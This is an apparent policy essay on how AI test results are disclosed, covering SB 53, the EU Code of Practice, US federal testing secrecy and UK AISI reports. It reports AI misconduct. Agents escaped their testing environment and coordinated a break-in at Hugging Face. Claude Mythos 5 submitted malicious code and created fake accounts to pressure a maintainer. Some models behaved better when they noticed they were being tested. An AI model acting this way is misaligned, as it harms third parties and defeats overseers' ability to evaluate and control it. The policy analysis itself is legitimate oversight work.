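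Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the contracts outside testers sign are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. METR disclosed one such contract term in its August 2025 report on GPT-5, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. It is reasonable for a developer to check a report for leaked secrets, but a right of approval can also be used to soften criticism, and most readers never learn whether the developer had that right.

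Test reports seldom include much detail about the testers or the access they had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various topics. The average score was 0.35 for testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how testers were chosen and paid.

Confidentiality terms can hinder defence. In a letter quoted in Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, US Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to the secrecy around Mythos Preview, writing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Financial regulators had also pressed for wider sharing. Anthropic then allowed its partners to share their findings, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

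### Independent review, and the charge of embarrassment

The most common proposal is to publish a redacted report and let an independent party read the full version. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that precautions other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, can probably contain the risk of leaks.

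In October 2025, Anthropic published a partly redacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. METR read a fuller version and published its own review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but had reservations about parts of its argument.

Critics object that a company can call almost anything a hazard, including results that would merely embarrass it. The company has an obvious temptation to do so because it controls both the label and the evidence. The concept also lends itself to this use, since Bostrom's own list includes an "embarrassment hazard". Charnock and colleagues likewise mention reputational damage alongside stolen secrets and misuse when they discuss the security risks of giving testers more access.

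The reply is that some of the danger is real, and that companies do publish unflattering findings. Publishing working exploits for thousands of unpatched flaws would help attackers. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic admitted that the model had in rare cases taken clearly forbidden actions. The company also admitted discovering late in testing that it might be underestimating the model's abilities. These admissions count in Anthropic's favour, but it may still have left out worse findings.

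Danger is a convincing reason to withhold a working exploit, but a much weaker one for withholding a score, a sample size or the name of an outside tester. For cases in between, an independent reviewer can judge whether a redaction protects the public or the company, but only if the contract lets the reviewer publish the conclusion.

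## California's disclosure law and the unpublished US federal testing framework

Under the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024, American companies decided when to publish test results and what to leave out. A California law, SB 53, has limited that discretion since January 2026. In summer 2026 the federal government set up a process for testing models before release but refused to publish the rules.

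### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It imposes extra duties on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| What the company must produce | Which companies | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
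| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; major changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use | All covered developers | By release | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | By release | The public |
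| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

A company can put the release material in its system card. If it substantially modifies a model, it owes a new report.

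If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish a report on the day it released the model. Calling the model "experimental" would probably not have exempted it. The law exempts sharing a model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Google said it wanted feedback, but a release to hundreds of millions of users is hard to fit within that exemption. OpenAI's "not a frontier model" argument would depend on whether the model met the law's computing threshold, though outsiders can rarely check this because companies seldom publish how much computing they used.

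The law is much less demanding about content. It covers only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A company can therefore leave out most jailbreak and prompt injection results unless they formed part of its catastrophic risk assessment. It only has to publish summaries, with no minimum detail about methods or sample sizes, and doesn't have to name its outside testers. Google's April 2025 card would have failed because it lacked results, but leaving the testers unnamed in its June report would probably have been allowed.

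Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than silent omission, but the law doesn't assign anyone to read the unredacted version and judge whether the redactions are justified. A company can also avoid these requirements by writing a summary so vague that it has nothing to redact.

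The summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office must restrict them to staff who need them. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The law requires no such report about internal use, which Stein-Perlman considered the larger source of risk.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.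 California passed separate laws on AI audits in September 2026. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

### Two tests of the law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring any model at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving its developer, and alleged that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It said it was confident it had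 complied with the law.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the dispute is over the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote. The Midas Project could make its case because both the framework and the system card were public, which counts in favour of the law. But a company that wants to avoid such complaints can write a vaguer framework, or change its existing one as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for breaking a framework, so ambiguity in the framework may not be a complete defence.

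The other test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the lawsuit described below, OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. Using about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, with some 700 joining the attack.

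SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public any of this. A company does not have to publish test results until it releases a model, and these models were in internal testing. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, which a website break-in normally does not cause. One kind requires no actual harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents' conduct fits this definition. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it only confidentially to the emergency office, and the public would have had to wait for the anonymised summary in 2027.

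### Europe's confidential reports

By contrast, companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, covering the risk assessment and safeguards. They publish a summary only if, and as far as, necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

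European regulators should therefore learn more than Californian officials, who receive the same release reports as the public. The European public has a weaker claim to information, because a company can argue that a summary is unnecessary.

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce those duties with fines. Companies that do not sign the Code must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

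### Washington stops publishing

The main US federal body for testing AI models has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has since become CAISSI, whose mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

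On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". Developers and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It directs officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention the public.

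A week later, on 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources linked the decision to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to work with other agencies.

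The halt was only partial. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to those of Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed six days later. The later publications NIST lists include an item on Z.ai's next model and general guidance, but no report on an individual American model.

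Security alone does not easily explain this pattern, because attackers can learn from the GLM-5.2 report that a free model will help them write exploits. CAISI could answer that this gives little away, since users can remove a downloadable model's safeguards anyway. CAISI can also test downloadable models without any company's cooperation, whereas it needs agreements with developers to access unreleased American models. Still, a reader of CAISI's recent work would learn much more about weaknesses in Chinese safeguards than in American ones. The June instruction may have made little difference to this, since the last tests of American models in NIST's list appear to be joint ones with Britain from late 2024.

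Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to allow publication where possible, arguing in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) that CAISI's research helps American developers compete. In August, the Democratic representative Ro Khanna asked why officials had blocked the reports. Khanna (2026) also criticised CAISI for refusing to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI, so the agency apparently withheld some material about Chinese models too.

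Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he started in April. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, but did not publish it. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but said that didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its completion on 4 August. The White House invited selected companies to meetings to review it that day.

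Most of what the public knows about the federal testing framework's contents comes from unnamed sources who had been briefed on White House meetings and spoke to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) relays their account. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition, and it excludes open models. Officials from several parts of the government would review a model for 30 days, during which the developer would keep it in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use.

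Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus obtained them and wrote that they revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

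On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the government's list:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the protection for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice.
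- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government offered on its legal authority. It cited the same protection for deliberations and legal advice.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in total, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government cited national security, the 2015 act and commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists.

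The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

### Who should be trusted with the results

The best security argument for this secrecy is that an adversary who knew the NSA's threshold and a model's score would know which American models were most worth stealing, and that a list of companies with early access would show a hacker where to look for them. Developers may also hand over unreleased models more readily if they expect officials to keep the findings confidential.

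These arguments are much weaker reasons for hiding the framework's rules. Protect Democracy wants the text, the terms of participation, the legal basis, the names of those with early access, and the way the government chose them. It has not asked for the classified tests or thresholds. AI companies have already seen the text. Publishing the names is harder to justify, for the reason just given, but the government could publish its selection criteria without them.

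Protect Democracy's main worry is favouritism. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and a company the government leaves out cannot tell whether it failed a security test or lacked political connections. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group accuses the administration of playing companies off against each other and retaliating against AI firms that restrict how their technology is used. Earlier in 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

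Although the framework is called voluntary, developers may also not feel free to decline a request for early access after what happened to Anthropic in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply with an export control order, which led it to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Government-approved partners were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. This does not prove that officials have misused the framework. Protect Democracy is not a neutral source, since it is a party to the lawsuit, but it is right that outsiders have no way to check.

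If only the government sees the results, a lot depends on its competence. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration has cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies in charge of the classified tests, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Jake Taylor, who helped set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public safety benchmarks that outsiders can interpret (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Publishing the questions can spoil a test, so publishing the methods and keeping the questions secret seems more practical.

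Federal secrecy could also weaken California's law. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and the executive order calls for nondisclosure requirements when companies share their models. If a company signed a contract forbidding it to reveal test results, it might no longer have to summarize them for the public. It is unknown whether any such contract exists.

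### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute also sees models before release, but it publishes some of what it finds. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 that the institute ran that July with live internet access and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

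The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

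This is a good example of a result worth publishing, because it gives attackers little help and shows other developers that a model's stated views about harm can be a poor guide to its actions. The institute also disclosed its own risky decision to give a model without cyber safeguards access to the open internet. But it published the detailed account about three months after the test, and it chose what to include.

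The United States has reportedly asked to test new models before the institute sees them. Executive Order 14409 similarly offers the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. If developers agree and keep to their release dates, the institute will have less time to find problems before the public starts using a model.
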